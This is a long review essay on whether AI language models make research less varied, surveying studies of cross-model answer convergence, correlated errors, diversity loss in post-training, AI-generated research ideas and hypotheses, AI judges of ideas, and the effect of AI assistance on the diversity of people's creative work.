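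Larivière, Gingras and Archambault (2009) disputed this in *The decline in the concentration of citations, 1900–2007*. They measured what share of papers received at least one citation within two or five years, and how many papers it took to account for 20%, 50% and 80% of all citations. Citations had become more widely spread in the natural sciences, medicine and the social sciences, and they found no sign that the internet had reversed this trend.

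The two results can both be true. Evans tried to isolate the effect of online access by comparing journals that had put different numbers of back issues online. Larivière and colleagues measured the overall trend, which also reflects everything else that changed. Reference lists grew longer, for example, and a scientist who cites 50 papers has room for obscure ones that a scientist citing 15 would leave out. Online access could have narrowed the range of papers cited while longer reference lists widened it by more.

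Some studies of whether AI narrows research compare scientists who use it with those who don't, while others follow a whole field over time. The first kind could find narrowing where the second finds none, and both could be right.

The findings of Larivière and colleagues may be compatible with those of Chu and Evans, who found citations becoming more concentrated as fields grew. Larivière and colleagues counted only citations to papers a few years old, whereas Chu and Evans also counted citations to the classics. Citations to new papers could have become more evenly spread even as the classics received a larger share of the total.

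## How alike are different AI models, and why?

Evans argued that online search leads scientists quickly to the prevailing opinion, but a page of search results lists work by different authors, whereas scientists who ask the same language model the same question all get their answers from one source. A field could still stay varied if its members used models that differ, for example ChatGPT in one laboratory and Claude in another. Researchers have tested how much the models differ, but mostly with everyday requests, such as asking for a slogan or the name of a tree.

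### Questions with many good answers

For *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Jiang, Chai and colleagues collected about 26,000 real chatbot questions that have no single right answer. They asked 25 models 100 of these questions, 50 times each, and compared the replies by their embeddings. In 79% of cases, a model's 50 replies to a question had an average similarity above 0.8. Replies from two different models were nearly as similar, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82 depending on the pair. Two models from Alibaba wrote the same motto for a self-help page: "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself."

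Schaeffer and colleagues' stricter baseline is a similarity of about 0.7 between different ideas in reply to the same question. The least similar pairs of models show little or no convergence relative to this baseline, but the more similar pairs show some.

Jiang and colleagues' best-known example was a request for a metaphor about time. They plotted the replies in two dimensions and saw two groups, "time is a river" and "time is a weaver". Schaeffer and colleagues later had a language model label 2,150 of the original replies by content, and found that 90.2% mentioned a river and only 3.3% mentioned weaving, fewer than mentioned a thief. They also found that time was among the least varied of the twelve topics they tried.

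Jiang and colleagues also found that the 50 most similar replies to each question came from about eight models on average. If every model had its own distinctive answers, all 50 would come from one model. Schaeffer and colleagues calculate that if the models were interchangeable, the 50 would come from about 22 of them. Eight is closer to the figure for distinctive models than to the figure for interchangeable ones.

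The largest gap is the lack of usable human answers to the same questions. People have compared time to a river since Heraclitus, so human writers might often choose that metaphor too. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human replies online, but excluded them because they suspected that AI had written most of them. They conclude that the published evidence doesn't settle whether the hivemind is real.

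### The same creativity tests for models and people

Wenger and Kenett (2025), in *We're Different, We're the Same*, compared 22 models with 102 people on three standard creativity tests: listing unusual uses for an object such as a fork, writing a chain of 20 words in which each follows from the last, and naming ten unrelated words. They scored each set of answers for originality, then measured the average distance between different people's answers and between different models' answers. For the model distances, they used one model from each of seven companies.

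| Test | Originality, models | Originality, people | Distance between models | Distance between people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses for an object | 0.711 | 0.696 | 0.459 | 0.738 |
| Chain of words | 0.603 | 0.637 | 0.534 | 0.835 |
| Unrelated words | 0.801 | 0.753 | 0.665 | 0.819 |

The models were slightly more original than people on two tests and less original on the third, but on all three the models' answers were much more alike than people's. Part of the difference on the first test came from format, since the gap in distance halved from 0.28 to 0.14 when Wenger and Kenett counted only one-word uses. Some of the online participants may have secretly used AI, but that would have made the human answers more alike and the gap smaller.

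Using models from different companies added little diversity. Five models from Meta's Llama family had an average distance of 0.441 on the first test, compared with 0.445 for models from different companies.

The models may also be getting more alike. Patel, Crossman and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?*, compared models from different companies released between March 2023 and July 2026. On the unusual-uses test, the average embedding distance between the models' answers fell from about 0.50 to below 0.40. On Jiang and colleagues' questions, it fell only from about 0.34 to just above 0.32. Embeddings reflect format as well as ideas, so some of the drop could come from newer models formatting their lists in similar ways.

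### The one-word census

Asking models for a single word and counting exact matches avoids the problem with embeddings. *The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) put 96 requests such as "Name a tree" to 105 models, eight times each. Oak made up 95% of the answers for trees, and hammer made up 95% for tools. In 28 of the 96 categories, one answer made up at least 80% of responses. When asked simply to pick a word, the models chose "serendipity" 46% of the time.

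People agree on oak too, but much less than the models do. Parikh compared the models with the first answers that American students gave in a study from around 2004, using 20 of the categories. The most common answer made up 36% of the students' answers on average and 69% of the models'. For trees, oak made up 31% of the students' answers. For countries, the models' answers were less concentrated than those of the students, two-thirds of whom named the United States. The students were a narrow group, so a broader sample of people would probably have varied more.

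When models didn't give the most common answer, they mostly gave the same second choice. Of the condiments they named other than ketchup, 91% were mustard. A person who consults three assistants is, in Parikh's words, "drawing three samples from nearly the same distribution".

Some models stood out. Claude Fable 5 named gouda as its cheese in all eight runs, while most other models said cheddar. Nearly a third of the answers from Microsoft's Phi-4 were unique to it, though some were wrong, such as "barometer" for a type of weather. Parikh found no general trend over time after separating small models from large ones. Newer GPT, Gemini, Grok and Qwen models gave more conventional answers than older ones, while several recent Claude models gave less conventional ones. These results conflict with the steady decline that Patel and colleagues reported. I would trust the exact matches more on whether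 models make the same choice, but one-word answers can't show whether longer answers are converging.

### Shared mistakes

Agreement between models can do harm when they give the same wrong answer. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) used multiple-choice results from two public leaderboards to measure how often two models picked the same wrong answer when both were wrong. On one leaderboard, with 71 models, the rate was 60%, when random picks would match 33% of the time. On the other, with 349 models and more options per question, it was 42%, against 13% by chance.

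Two models would match on 60% of these questions if they gave the same wrong answer on 40% of them and picked at random among the three wrong options on the rest (0.4 + 0.6 × ⅓). This rate suggests that a panel of models is equivalent to fewer independent judges than it has members, though the exact number depends on a correlation that the rate doesn't measure. Random picking is also a low baseline, because exam writers include tempting wrong options and people might fall for the same ones.

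Models from the same company or built on the same design made more similar mistakes. More accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even after Kim and colleagues controlled for company, design and size. Two models, one from Google and one from the company Writer, gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions both got wrong, although neither company has announced a connection.

Shared mistakes also make models poor judges of one another. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the key for grading others, models less accurate than that one scored too high, because a wrong answer counted as right whenever the key contained the same mistake.

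### Why the models converge

*Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) points to several reasons models answer alike. Developers train them on much of the same text, including large collections such as Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages, and use similar network designs and training methods. But shared text doesn't explain why one answer dominates. Parikh found that the models' favourite was the most common word in only 14 of the 96 categories. "Potato" is a more common word than "carrot", yet it made up only 4 of 828 answers for vegetables. If models had picked among their answers in proportion to how often each word appears in ordinary text, the favourite would have made up about 12% of answers on average instead of 63%.

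Training a model to predict text makes common continuations more probable. If 31 of every 100 texts continue with "oak", the best prediction gives "oak" a 31% chance, so a perfect predictor would name an oak about as often as people do. It would still reduce variety in one way, because it blends the habits of millions of writers. When a hundred people who each have a favourite tree use the same model, they all draw on that blend instead of their own habits.

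Post-training can then turn a modest favourite into a dominant one. It usually starts with example answers, a stage called supervised fine-tuning, and often goes on to ratings. A common form of training on ratings aims for

$$p_{\text{new}}(a) \propto p_{\text{old}}(a)\, e^{s(a)/\beta}$$

where *p* is the chance of answer *a* before and after, *s* is its score, and β sets how closely the model must stay to its earlier behaviour. Suppose the model gives answer A 60% of the time and B 40%, and A scores one point higher. With β at 0.5, the odds of A over B rise by a factor of *e*², or about 7.4, from 1.5 to 11. A now appears 92% of the time, although many raters may have liked B better.

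Human ratings, like training on prediction, push models toward likely answers. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) cites evidence that people tend to favour answers the model was already likely to give, even among equally correct ones. Developers often replace human raters with a reward model trained to predict their ratings. Jiang and colleagues collected 25 human ratings for each of hundreds of replies, and found that reward models matched the average rating less well when people disagreed or liked several replies about equally. Training on reward models' scores could therefore teach a model to arbitrarily favour one of several equally good answers.

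Developers also train models on other models' output, which can pass on their habits. Parikh found a possible trace of this in OLMo 3.1, a model whose developer publishes its training data and a copy of the model from each training stage. Before post-training, it never chose "serendipity" in 199 tries. After supervised fine-tuning, it chose the word 14% of the time, and later stages of training reduced this to 2%. The fine-tuning data included AI-written examples of a tool that returns random words, most often "serendipity", but this is only a correlation.

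### Where in training does the variety go?

If post-training causes most of the narrowing, developers can reduce it. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) compared an Olmo 3 base model, which has had no post-training, with three sets of Olmo 3 models made from it. They collected 16 answers to each prompt across 15 kinds of task and measured how much the answers differed.

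| Version of the model | Change after fine-tuning on examples | Change after training on preferred answers | Change after training on rewards | Variety kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think (reasons before answering) | −62% | −4% | +4% | 38% |
| Instruct (answers directly) | −38% | −23% | −5% | 34% |
| RL-Zero (rewards only) | none | none | −7% | 93% |

The Think and Instruct versions ended up with similar variety but lost it at different stages. The Think version's fine-tuning examples came from two other models, while the Instruct version's came from a wider range of sources. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the training data matters as well as the method. The comparison is confounded, though, because the Instruct version started from the fine-tuned Think version and regained some of the lost variety.

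Some of this loss of diversity is welcome. Peter, Simperl and Devlin (2026) point out in *Narrowing the Horizon* that post-training should make answers more accurate and less toxic, which can make them less varied. On a set of school maths problems, the base model was right 56% of the time and the Think version 93%. Among correct answers alone, Karouzos and colleagues still found 83% of the loss on an instruction-following test, but only 38% on a set of short programming problems.

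In *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, Fortier, Chen and West (2026) argue that the narrowing starts earlier. They fine-tuned a base model, Llama 3.1, on about a thousand examples, including 30 metaphors to teach it the format. The model then clearly favoured certain metaphors for time, nostalgia, doubt and language, though none of the examples had covered these topics.

Fortier and colleagues next added one metaphor for each topic. The metaphor's image appeared in 48% to 92% of replies when it was already the model's favourite, but in 1% to 12% when it was the model's sixth most common. After they added "Time is a sandwich", the model still wrote about rivers, and it picked up such odd examples only after five to seven copies. They conclude that fine-tuning reveals and amplifies preferences the base model already has, but rarely introduces new ones.

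Parikh's results suggest that both accounts are partly right, because the most popular answer was usually already the most likely one in the base model, and post-training made it more likely. Parikh took the models' most popular answers in each category, about six of them, and checked which one had the highest probability in each base model. That answer was the overall favourite in 56% to 68% of categories, against 17% by chance. In the largest OLMo model, fine-tuning didn't change how often the favourite came first, but it raised the favourite's average share of the probability from 44% to 58%.

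The size of that lead depends on the developer. The Chinese company DeepSeek built its models V3-0324 and V3.2 on the same base. V3-0324 gave eight identical answers in 35 of the 96 categories, while V3.2, which had further training, did so in only seven.

### Why asking again doesn't bring back rare answers

Asking the same model many times may not recover the rare answers, because each reply is a new draw from the same probabilities. In the earlier comparison, 14% of students named an orange when asked for a fruit, so asking five students would give a better-than-even chance of hearing it. The models said "orange" in 3 of 828 answers. At that rate, the same chance would take about 190 replies, and nobody would know in advance to wait for "orange". In Karouzos and colleagues' tests on school maths, 16 answers from the post-trained models contained barely more variety than a single answer.

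Some software also removes unlikely words before it picks one at random. A common setting, top-p, keeps only the smallest set of most likely words whose chances add up to at least a chosen total, such as 90%. If "river" has a 92% chance, it is the only word left, so the software picks it on every try.

Raising a model's temperature makes unlikely words more probable at every step of a sentence, even where only one word makes sense. Rios-Sialer (2026), in *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs*, cites evidence that this adds more incoherence than novelty. When Jiang and colleagues tried a sampling method meant to avoid that problem, 61% of pairs of replies still scored above 0.8 for similarity. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that nobody has shown that this method adds variety, so its failure doesn't rule out other remedies.

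They had more success rewording the request. When they told models to write as a poet known for startling images, or to avoid the metaphor most models would choose, the most common idea's share of the classifiable replies fell from 48% to about 35%. The effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could be chance. Parikh found something similar when asking 44 models for an unusual fruit. The models named 12 different fruits instead of four, but 44% of the answers were durian.

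## Do AI systems propose a narrower range of research ideas than scientists?

If every AI model gives a field the same research idea, other ideas may go untried. The best-known early test of models' research ideas, *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), measured quality rather than variety. Chenglei Si, Diyi Yang and Tatsunori Hashimoto recruited more than 100 researchers in natural language processing, the part of computer science that deals with human language. Some wrote ideas, and others reviewed these alongside a language model's ideas without knowing which were which. The reviewers rated the model's ideas as slightly less feasible than the experts' but more novel. Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) note in *IdeaTaste* that this advantage narrowed in follow-up work, once researchers carried the ideas out.

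Si and colleagues also noticed that their model's ideas lacked diversity, which reviewers can't see when they judge one idea at a time. Three large studies in 2026 compared whole sets of ideas. Two, by Tang and Yang and by Chen and colleagues, gave models a few papers and asked for a new idea. The third, *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026), gave models a puzzle and asked for hypotheses.

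| Study | What the models received | What they proposed | Human comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tang and Yang | Five related papers, usually with a search tool | A question and a method | Papers in the same area, and later papers that cite the five |
| Chen and colleagues | Titles and abstracts of four to eight earlier papers | A motivation and a method | The published paper that built on the earlier ones |
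| Bao and colleagues | A puzzle from a preprint, with background | Hypotheses | The authors' own hypotheses |

### Ideas from a handful of papers

Tang and Yang found that AI models' research ideas were more concentrated than those in human papers in 11 of 12 fields, with mathematics the exception. They sorted papers from 2020 to 2025 into 155 research areas across these fields, grouping papers that cite the same earlier work, and drew 11,520 sets of five related papers from these areas. They then ran five agent designs on the sets, using GPT-5.4 and four smaller open models. One design was a plain prompt, and the other four could also search the literature. The agents produced 219,655 usable ideas. Exploration breadth, the average distance between ideas in the same area, was 0.554 for the models' ideas and 0.599 for human papers.

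Using several models closes only about a third of this gap, as ideas from different models were 0.570 apart on average. Even if the scientists in a field divided themselves among these five models, the models' suggestions would still cover a narrower range than the published papers.

Asking for originality didn't fix the narrow range either. Agent Laboratory's prompt calls for ideas that are "very innovative and unlike anything seen before", yet its ideas had the lowest breadth of the five designs, 0.541. They were also the furthest from the papers the model started with. Tang and Yang measured the distance between each idea and the average of its five starting papers, which was 0.382 for Agent Laboratory and 0.265 for the plain prompt. Agent Laboratory's ideas differed more from their sources, but often in similar ways.

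Across all designs, the model's ideas had an average distance of 0.322 from the five starting papers, against 0.410 for later human papers that cited at least one of the five. This comparison favors the human papers, because a paper may cite one of the five for a single technique and have nothing to do with the other four, while the model was given all five. A scientist who read only those five papers might have stayed close to them too.

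Two other results from Tang and Yang are weaker evidence about variety. The models' ideas covered 28.5% of the most common keywords in the next year's papers, compared with 36.5% for the later human papers. But this measures how well the ideas match what scientists did next, and a very original set of ideas could score badly. Tang and Yang also estimated the ideas' likely impact from the citations of the 20 most similar human papers, and the estimate was 21% lower than the real figure for follow-on papers. The estimate is weak evidence of impact, because the same method predicted human papers' citations with a correlation of only 0.155.

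Chen and colleagues compared kinds of ideas instead of distances. They collected 11,683 papers from three leading machine-learning conferences and the journal *Nature Communications*, and used a language model to identify the earlier papers each one built on. They then gave nine models summaries of those earlier papers and had them propose ideas. One of the nine, GPT-5.4-mini, also labelled every human and machine idea by the kind of gap it addressed and the kind of method it used.

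Across the nine models, 47.1% to 64.2% of ideas started from the observation that separate bodies of work needed connecting, compared with 12.1% of human ideas. Methods that mainly combined or unified existing approaches appeared in 22.5% to 38.7% of the models' ideas and 5.1% of human ideas. Normalised entropy, which is 1 for a perfectly even spread, was 0.550 to 0.758 for the gaps the models addressed and 0.926 for the gaps humans addressed. The difference was smaller for methods, where the models scored 0.723 to 0.879 and humans scored 0.920.

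Chen and colleagues tested three model families at two sizes, and in each family the larger model spread its ideas less widely across the kinds of research gap, as measured by entropy. The strongest models wrote good individual proposals. On a scale from 0 to 3 for how precisely an idea identified a mechanism or limiting factor, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 2.60 and the human papers scored 2.56.

Part of this difference probably comes from the task. The prompt told the models to identify gaps across the papers they had received, and anyone given six abstracts and that instruction would be tempted to propose connecting them. The scientists who wrote the real papers had no such instruction and could start from a failed experiment or a new instrument. The figures of 47% to 64% may therefore reflect this prompt rather than a general preference for connecting things.

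### Hypotheses for a ready-made puzzle

Bao and colleagues took 121,640 preprints in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science, all posted after 2023. A reasoning model, o3-mini, extracted each paper's central puzzle, its background and the authors' hypotheses. The researchers discarded puzzles whose wording was too close to the authors' answer. They gave the rest to 26 models, each of which proposed as many hypotheses as the authors had.

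Scientists each rated five of the AI hypotheses for their own preprint. They scored each hypothesis from 1 to 9 on novelty, feasibility, the chance that it was true, and their willingness to pursue it. Of the 6,749 scientists who took part, 5,259 supplied a total of 25,139 usable sets of ratings.

The 19 models that answered without reasoning gave similar hypotheses for the same puzzle, which fits the earlier evidence that models converge. But the seven reasoning models produced hypotheses as varied as those of the human authors. Bao and colleagues measured this by subtracting the embedding of the puzzle from the embedding of the hypothesis, which gives an arrow from the puzzle to the hypothesis. They reduced these arrows to two or three dimensions and calculated how widely they spread. In one version of the test, the spread was 0.15 for reasoning models and 0.09 for the others, and the reasoning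 models did not differ significantly from the human authors.

The result held up with different embedding models and dimension-reduction methods. But two or three dimensions can capture only a small part of the variation among scientific hypotheses. Also, o3-mini, one of the seven reasoning models, had summarized the human hypotheses. Nearly all the authors approved the summaries, but the rewording may have made their hypotheses look more uniform than they were.

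### Why the studies disagree about reasoning

Newer and more capable models did not show a wider range in the other two studies. GPT-5.4 was the narrowest of Tang and Yang's five models, with a breadth of 0.518, compared with 0.585 for the matching human papers. However, the totals suggest they ran it only about 2,400 times, while they ran each of the others more than 57,000 times. In Chen and colleagues' test, GPT-OSS-120B, which OpenAI had released as a reasoning model, had the lowest entropy for the kind of gap.

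The most important difference is probably that Bao and colleagues supplied the question and the model only had to suggest an answer, whereas Tang and Yang's models also had to choose the question. They rarely chose one that was absent from the starting papers. If models narrow research mainly by returning to the same questions, a test that supplies thousands of different questions can't detect the narrowing. Reasoning may help a model consider more answers without helping it find new problems.

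The measures also differ. Bao and colleagues' spread score measures how varied a model's steps from puzzle to hypothesis are across thousands of puzzles. Tang and Yang's score measures how far apart ideas are within one research area. A model could take many kinds of step across biology and still give most cancer researchers similar advice.

Bao and colleagues also tested older models, all from 2025 or earlier, while most of Chen and colleagues' are from 2026. Five of the seven reasoning models in Bao's study came from OpenAI, and the comparison group included some very small models. Bao's result may therefore partly reflect who built the models and how large they were, though Bao and colleagues say that size alone doesn't explain it.

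Even if reasoning models offer varied hypotheses, scientists may still pursue a narrow set of projects because they pick the safe and familiar ones. In Bao and colleagues' survey, scientists' willingness to pursue a hypothesis rose by about 0.31 points for each extra point they gave it for likelihood of being true, but by only 0.12 for each extra point for novelty. They were also more willing to pursue hypotheses that resembled their own work, although they rated these as less novel. Senior scientists were less willing to pursue any of the AI's hypotheses, including those they rated highly.

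These are stated intentions, and the scientists knew that AI had written the hypotheses. They also rated only AI hypotheses, so the survey can't show whether they would treat a colleague's suggestions differently.

### Proposing that nothing will happen

Each of the 26 models rarely proposed a null hypothesis, which predicts that an expected effect is absent. Suppose a study asks whether people become less hostile to the opposing political party when their social media feeds show them more of its views. A model will usually predict that they do, or that the effect depends on how partisan they are. In one preprint, researchers predicted no change because they thought a few months of different posts couldn't shift a stable identity.

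Scientists seldom predict that something will have no effect, and most AI models do so even less often. Only 0.8% of the papers in Bao and colleagues' collection included such a prediction, and nearly all the models made one for fewer than 0.4% of the puzzles. In 90.6% of the cases where scientists had predicted no effect, none of the 26 models did. Giving the models more background or web search didn't close the gap.

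The authors had an advantage, because many knew their own preliminary results. Some may have written the hypothesis after seeing the data, as is common in science. Bao and colleagues suggest that models learn to avoid null hypotheses because journals seldom publish null results, so the training data contain few of them. They found little sign that post-training was responsible, since base models did not consistently propose more null hypotheses than post-trained ones.

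If researchers take their ideas from these models, null results might become rarer in print. Bao and colleagues looked for this in 38,863,847 papers in medicine and social science from 2010 to 2025. They trained software to recognise statements of no effect, no difference or no relationship in the abstracts. On average, 74% of abstracts in medicine and 77% in social science contained no such statement. This share had been falling, perhaps because of reforms such as registering studies in advance, but it rose sharply in both fields after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. The rise was larger in medicine, where more papers use or study AI.

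Bao and colleagues also placed each paper in an embedding space and tracked the centre of each field from year to year. The centres moved away from their 2010 positions faster after 2022. In medicine, the average distance of papers from the centre grew briefly, then shrank.

The timing fits the idea that AI is narrowing research, but the analysis can't show that AI caused the changes because it doesn't identify which scientists used a language model. Other things changed at the same time, including the amount of research on COVID-19, which could have moved the centre of medicine in both directions. Researchers may also have turned to larger datasets, in which non-significant results are less common. Bao and colleagues tested one alternative explanation by asking a model to polish 100,000 abstracts from 2019. The proportion of null statements stayed the same, so AI editing alone is unlikely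 to explain the rise.

### AI judges

A laboratory that can generate thousands of ideas needs a way to choose among them, and the cheapest is to use another model. Bao and colleagues gave three models the same rating instructions as the scientists. No model's ratings correlated above 0.35 with the scientists' ratings on any question. The scientists gave weak ideas low scores, while the models scored nearly everything somewhat above the middle of the scale. Encouraging the models to use extreme scores made little difference.

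The models also rated the AI hypotheses as more novel than the authors' own. DeepSeek R1's average novelty scores were 7.30 for the AI hypotheses and 6.20 for the authors', and Gemini 2.5 Flash's were 6.67 and 4.36. Bao and colleagues say their expert ratings don't support this preference, but the ratings don't contradict it either, because the experts didn't compare AI hypotheses with human ones. The human reviewers in Si and colleagues' test also rated the AI ideas as more novel, so it is hard to tell whether the models were biased or judged fairly.

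The compressed scores are a clearer problem, because a model that rates nearly every idea as fairly good will choose among them almost at random or based on trivial differences. When Bao and colleagues converted the models' scores into choices between two hypotheses, the models agreed with the scientist less often than chance on most questions. Asked directly which hypothesis was better, they agreed 53% to 61% of the time, but rewording the question could change their answers.

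A model that Bao and colleagues trained on the scientists' ratings did better, reaching 69% for novelty in biology. They compare this with peer reviewers at 46 conferences, who agreed with one another on 61% of pairs of papers. The comparison isn't quite like for like, because the trained model saw each scientist's own hypotheses and had to predict that scientist's taste. Such a model might also favour familiar ideas if its training data did.

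### Are published papers a fair comparison?

Published papers come from thousands of people with different training, equipment and funding, while the models' ideas come from a few systems that receive very similar instructions. This affects breadth, measured as the average distance between ideas, because breadth depends on how many topics the ideas cover. If two ideas are on average 0.3 apart when they share a topic and 0.6 apart when they don't, a thousand ideas on one topic have a breadth of 0.3. If those ideas are spread evenly over ten topics, about a tenth of the pairs share a topic, so the breadth is 0.1 × 0.3 + 0.9 × 0.6, or 0.57. A scientist could remove most of the gap by telling the model which topics to work on.

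Zhong and colleagues tested this in four areas of computing. They had six models search papers published up to the end of 2025 and write more than 90,000 research proposals, which they compared with human papers from 2026. Their idea-diversity score is higher when a proposal shares less with its closest neighbours, in its problem, motivation, approach and research plan. The table shows the scores for one of the models, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, on a scale from 0 to 100:

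| Research area | No topic assigned | Shown which topics are crowded | Topics assigned, earlier proposals visible | Human papers from 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-learning systems | 17 | 15 | 53 | 85 |
| Code generation | 15 | 17 | 52 | 87 |
| World models | 19 | 14 | 53 | 84 |
| Automated research | 13 | 10 | 63 | 88 |

Assigning topics to the models nearly tripled or more than tripled their diversity score in every area. Under the same conditions, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 81 on machine-learning systems, close to the human score of 85. But a map of the field showing how crowded each topic was did not help Gemini spread its ideas across topics. The assigned topics came from the published literature, in proportion to how often they appeared there, so the models' added variety came from what human researchers had already produced.

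Variety also doesn't guarantee quality, because an AI proposal on something nobody else is working on may just be weak. In Zhong and colleagues' blinded expert review, the proposals that resembled no human paper did worst.

Similar prompts explain less of Tang and Yang's result, because Tang and Yang gave the models thousands of different sets of papers. Their totals suggest that each combination of an open model and an agent design received each set only once. The models' ideas were still more alike than the human papers. But those human papers were the ones the models started from, and an idea that draws on five papers tends to lie closer to the middle of a field than any one of them. Scientists working from the same sets might show some of the same narrowing.

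Publication also filters which human ideas appear in the comparison, and this could bias the result either way. Reviewers who dislike highly novel proposals make the published record narrower than the range of ideas scientists have. But when two laboratories have the same idea, they often don't both publish it, since the slower one may drop the project. This removes duplicates from the human ideas but not from the models' ideas.

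A fairer test would have several hundred scientists independently write ideas from the same papers, then compare their ideas with the models'. None of the three large studies did this. Si and colleagues did have experts write new ideas, but mainly to test quality.

The unequal comparison is still the right one for some purposes. If most scientists in a field start asking a few models for ideas with similar prompts, the models' suggestions will look like those in these experiments, and the published papers show roughly what the field would have done otherwise. The comparison is less useful for finding out how varied a model's ideas could be with better instructions.

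### A society of AI scientists

Research agents can also develop ideas over weeks, with criticism from other agents. Rehaan Ahmad, Samuel Schmidgall and colleagues reported one such experiment in *A Society of AI Scientists* (November 2026). In *A Society of 936 AI Scientists*, Maier (2026) describes how 936 agents from 35 human-run laboratories worked for twelve weeks and wrote 936 studies. People chose the research topics and provided the computers and budgets, while the agents wrote the code and the papers. About two-thirds of the agents ran on Claude models.

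Two Gemini models compared 202 of these studies with similar human preprints, with authorship hidden. On a 10-point scale, the agents' papers scored about two points higher for rigour and for careful claims, but 0.39 lower for novelty. The advantage in rigour and careful claims came entirely from one laboratory that had a structured procedure for replicating work. The novelty gap is small, but the true gap may be larger if these models favoured AI work, as Gemini 2.5 Flash did in Bao and colleagues' test.

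Ahmad and colleagues found a much larger gap in the agents' biggest topic, continual learning, which is about training a model on new material without it losing what it learned before. They compared 125 of the agents' studies with 166 papers accepted by major conferences. Ninety percent of the human papers introduced a new method, phenomenon, benchmark, metric or problem, compared with 20 percent of the agents' studies. The agents mostly diagnosed problems in test systems they had built themselves.

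Some of this gap comes from selection. Conferences tend to accept papers that introduce something new, so human preprints that introduced nothing new may not have been accepted, while the agents' studies weren't selected this way. But a difference of 70 percentage points is hard to explain by selection alone.

The agents readily reported null results. Only 22.6% of their studies supported the main hypothesis, and negative results earned the same credit as positive ones. The scarcity of null hypotheses in Bao and colleagues' study may therefore depend on what a model is asked to do. However, the agents often misread null results. Of 552 abstracts that reported them, 68% treated a lack of statistical significance as proof of no effect.

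In controlled trials, letting agents see each other's scores also made them less varied, because they converged on an early leader instead of exploring. Similarly, the doctors in Zollman's simulation all gave up on the better drug because they shared the same early results.

### Models that remain untested

The newest models in the three large comparisons are from the generation of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6. None of the comparisons includes GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4, the strongest public models at the end of 2026. We can't assume that newer models' ideas are more or less varied, because Parikh's one-word tests found changes in both directions.

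Newer systems can find things that people haven't. *No. 036* (Torres, 2026) describes a group of mathematicians who are trying to turn a computer-checked proof into one that people can read, because nobody yet understands it. But mathematicians had already chosen the problem, so the proof doesn't show whether the system would propose a wide range of problems if it chose them itself.

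## What happens to people's ideas when they use the same AI?

A model's narrow range of suggestions affects a field only if people adopt them. A scientist might reject a suggestion, combine it with private knowledge, or use it as a starting point for something different. To test how AI affects the variety of people's ideas, researchers have had some people do a creative task with AI and others do it alone, then compared how varied the two groups' work is. Most participants were not researchers, and most tasks were short, such as writing a few sentences of fiction or listing uses for a brick.

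### Better stories that are more alike

Doshi and Hauser (2024), in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, had 293 people in the United Kingdom write an eight-sentence adventure story for young readers. They randomly assigned the writers to three groups. One group worked alone, one could ask GPT-4 for a three-sentence story idea, and one could ask for up to five ideas. Another 600 people rated the stories without knowing that some writers had been offered AI ideas. The table compares the groups with access to AI with the writers who worked alone:

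| Access to AI | Novelty rating | Usefulness rating | Similarity to the group's other stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| One idea | +5.4% | +3.7% | +0.87 points |
| Up to five ideas | +8.1% | +9.0% | +0.72 points |

Usefulness here meant that a story suited its readers and could grow into a publishable book. Similarity is the cosine between a story's embedding and the average embedding of the group's other stories, multiplied by 100. The increase in similarity was less than one point, or about a tenth of the 8.1-point range that the unaided stories covered.

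Less creative writers gained the most. Before writing, everyone took the unrelated-words test that Wenger and Kenett also used. Among low scorers, access to five AI-generated ideas raised novelty by 10.7% and usefulness by 11.5%, which brought their stories level with those of high scorers. The high scorers' ratings hardly changed.

The stories became more alike partly because writers stayed close to what GPT-4 had given them. The experiment also sent GPT-4 the same request for everyone who had the same setting, and people who write their own requests might get more varied ideas. However, unlike at home, the writers couldn't paste in the AI's text, and pasting would probably have made the stories even more alike.

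### Why each person can gain while the group loses

Doshi and Hauser compare their result to a social dilemma, in which each person benefits from a choice that leaves the group worse off if everyone makes it. Suppose ten laboratories each have their own idea for curing a disease, and each idea independently has a 10% chance of working. An AI system offers an idea with a 15% chance, but gives the same one to every laboratory that asks.

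| Laboratories using the AI's idea | Chance that at least one idea works |
|---|---|
| 0 | 65% |
| 1 | 67% |
| 2 | 63% |
| 10 | 15% |

Every laboratory that switches raises its own chance of success from 10% to 15%. The first to switch also helps the field, because it replaces a weaker idea with a stronger one. The second only repeats that stronger idea, so the field gains nothing and loses the idea the second laboratory gave up.

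Kitcher's prize-seekers would avoid this trap if they knew that the others had received the same suggestion. If all ten laboratories shared the credit for the AI's idea, each would have only a 1.5% chance of the prize, and any of them would do better to return to its own idea. But people's conversations with a chatbot are usually private. The example is extreme, since AI systems don't give everyone identical ideas, and how much a field loses depends on how far the ideas overlap.

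### Nine people and one toy

The overlap was much larger in Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch's *ChatGPT Decreases Idea Diversity in Brainstorming* (2025), which reanalysed experiments by Byung Cheol Lee and Jaeyeon Chung. Each participant submitted one idea, such as a gift or a new use for a household item. Some used ChatGPT, while others searched the web or had no help. Raters found the ChatGPT users' ideas more creative on average. *A comment on "An Empirical Investigation of the Impact of ChatGPT on Creativity"* (Prochazka, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) reproduced these results using the original data and code.

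In one task, participants invented a toy using a brick and a fan. According to Knowledge at Wharton's *Does AI Limit Our Creativity?*, only 6% of the ChatGPT users' ideas were unique, compared with 100% in the human-only group. Nine ChatGPT users independently named their toy "Build-a-Breeze Castle".

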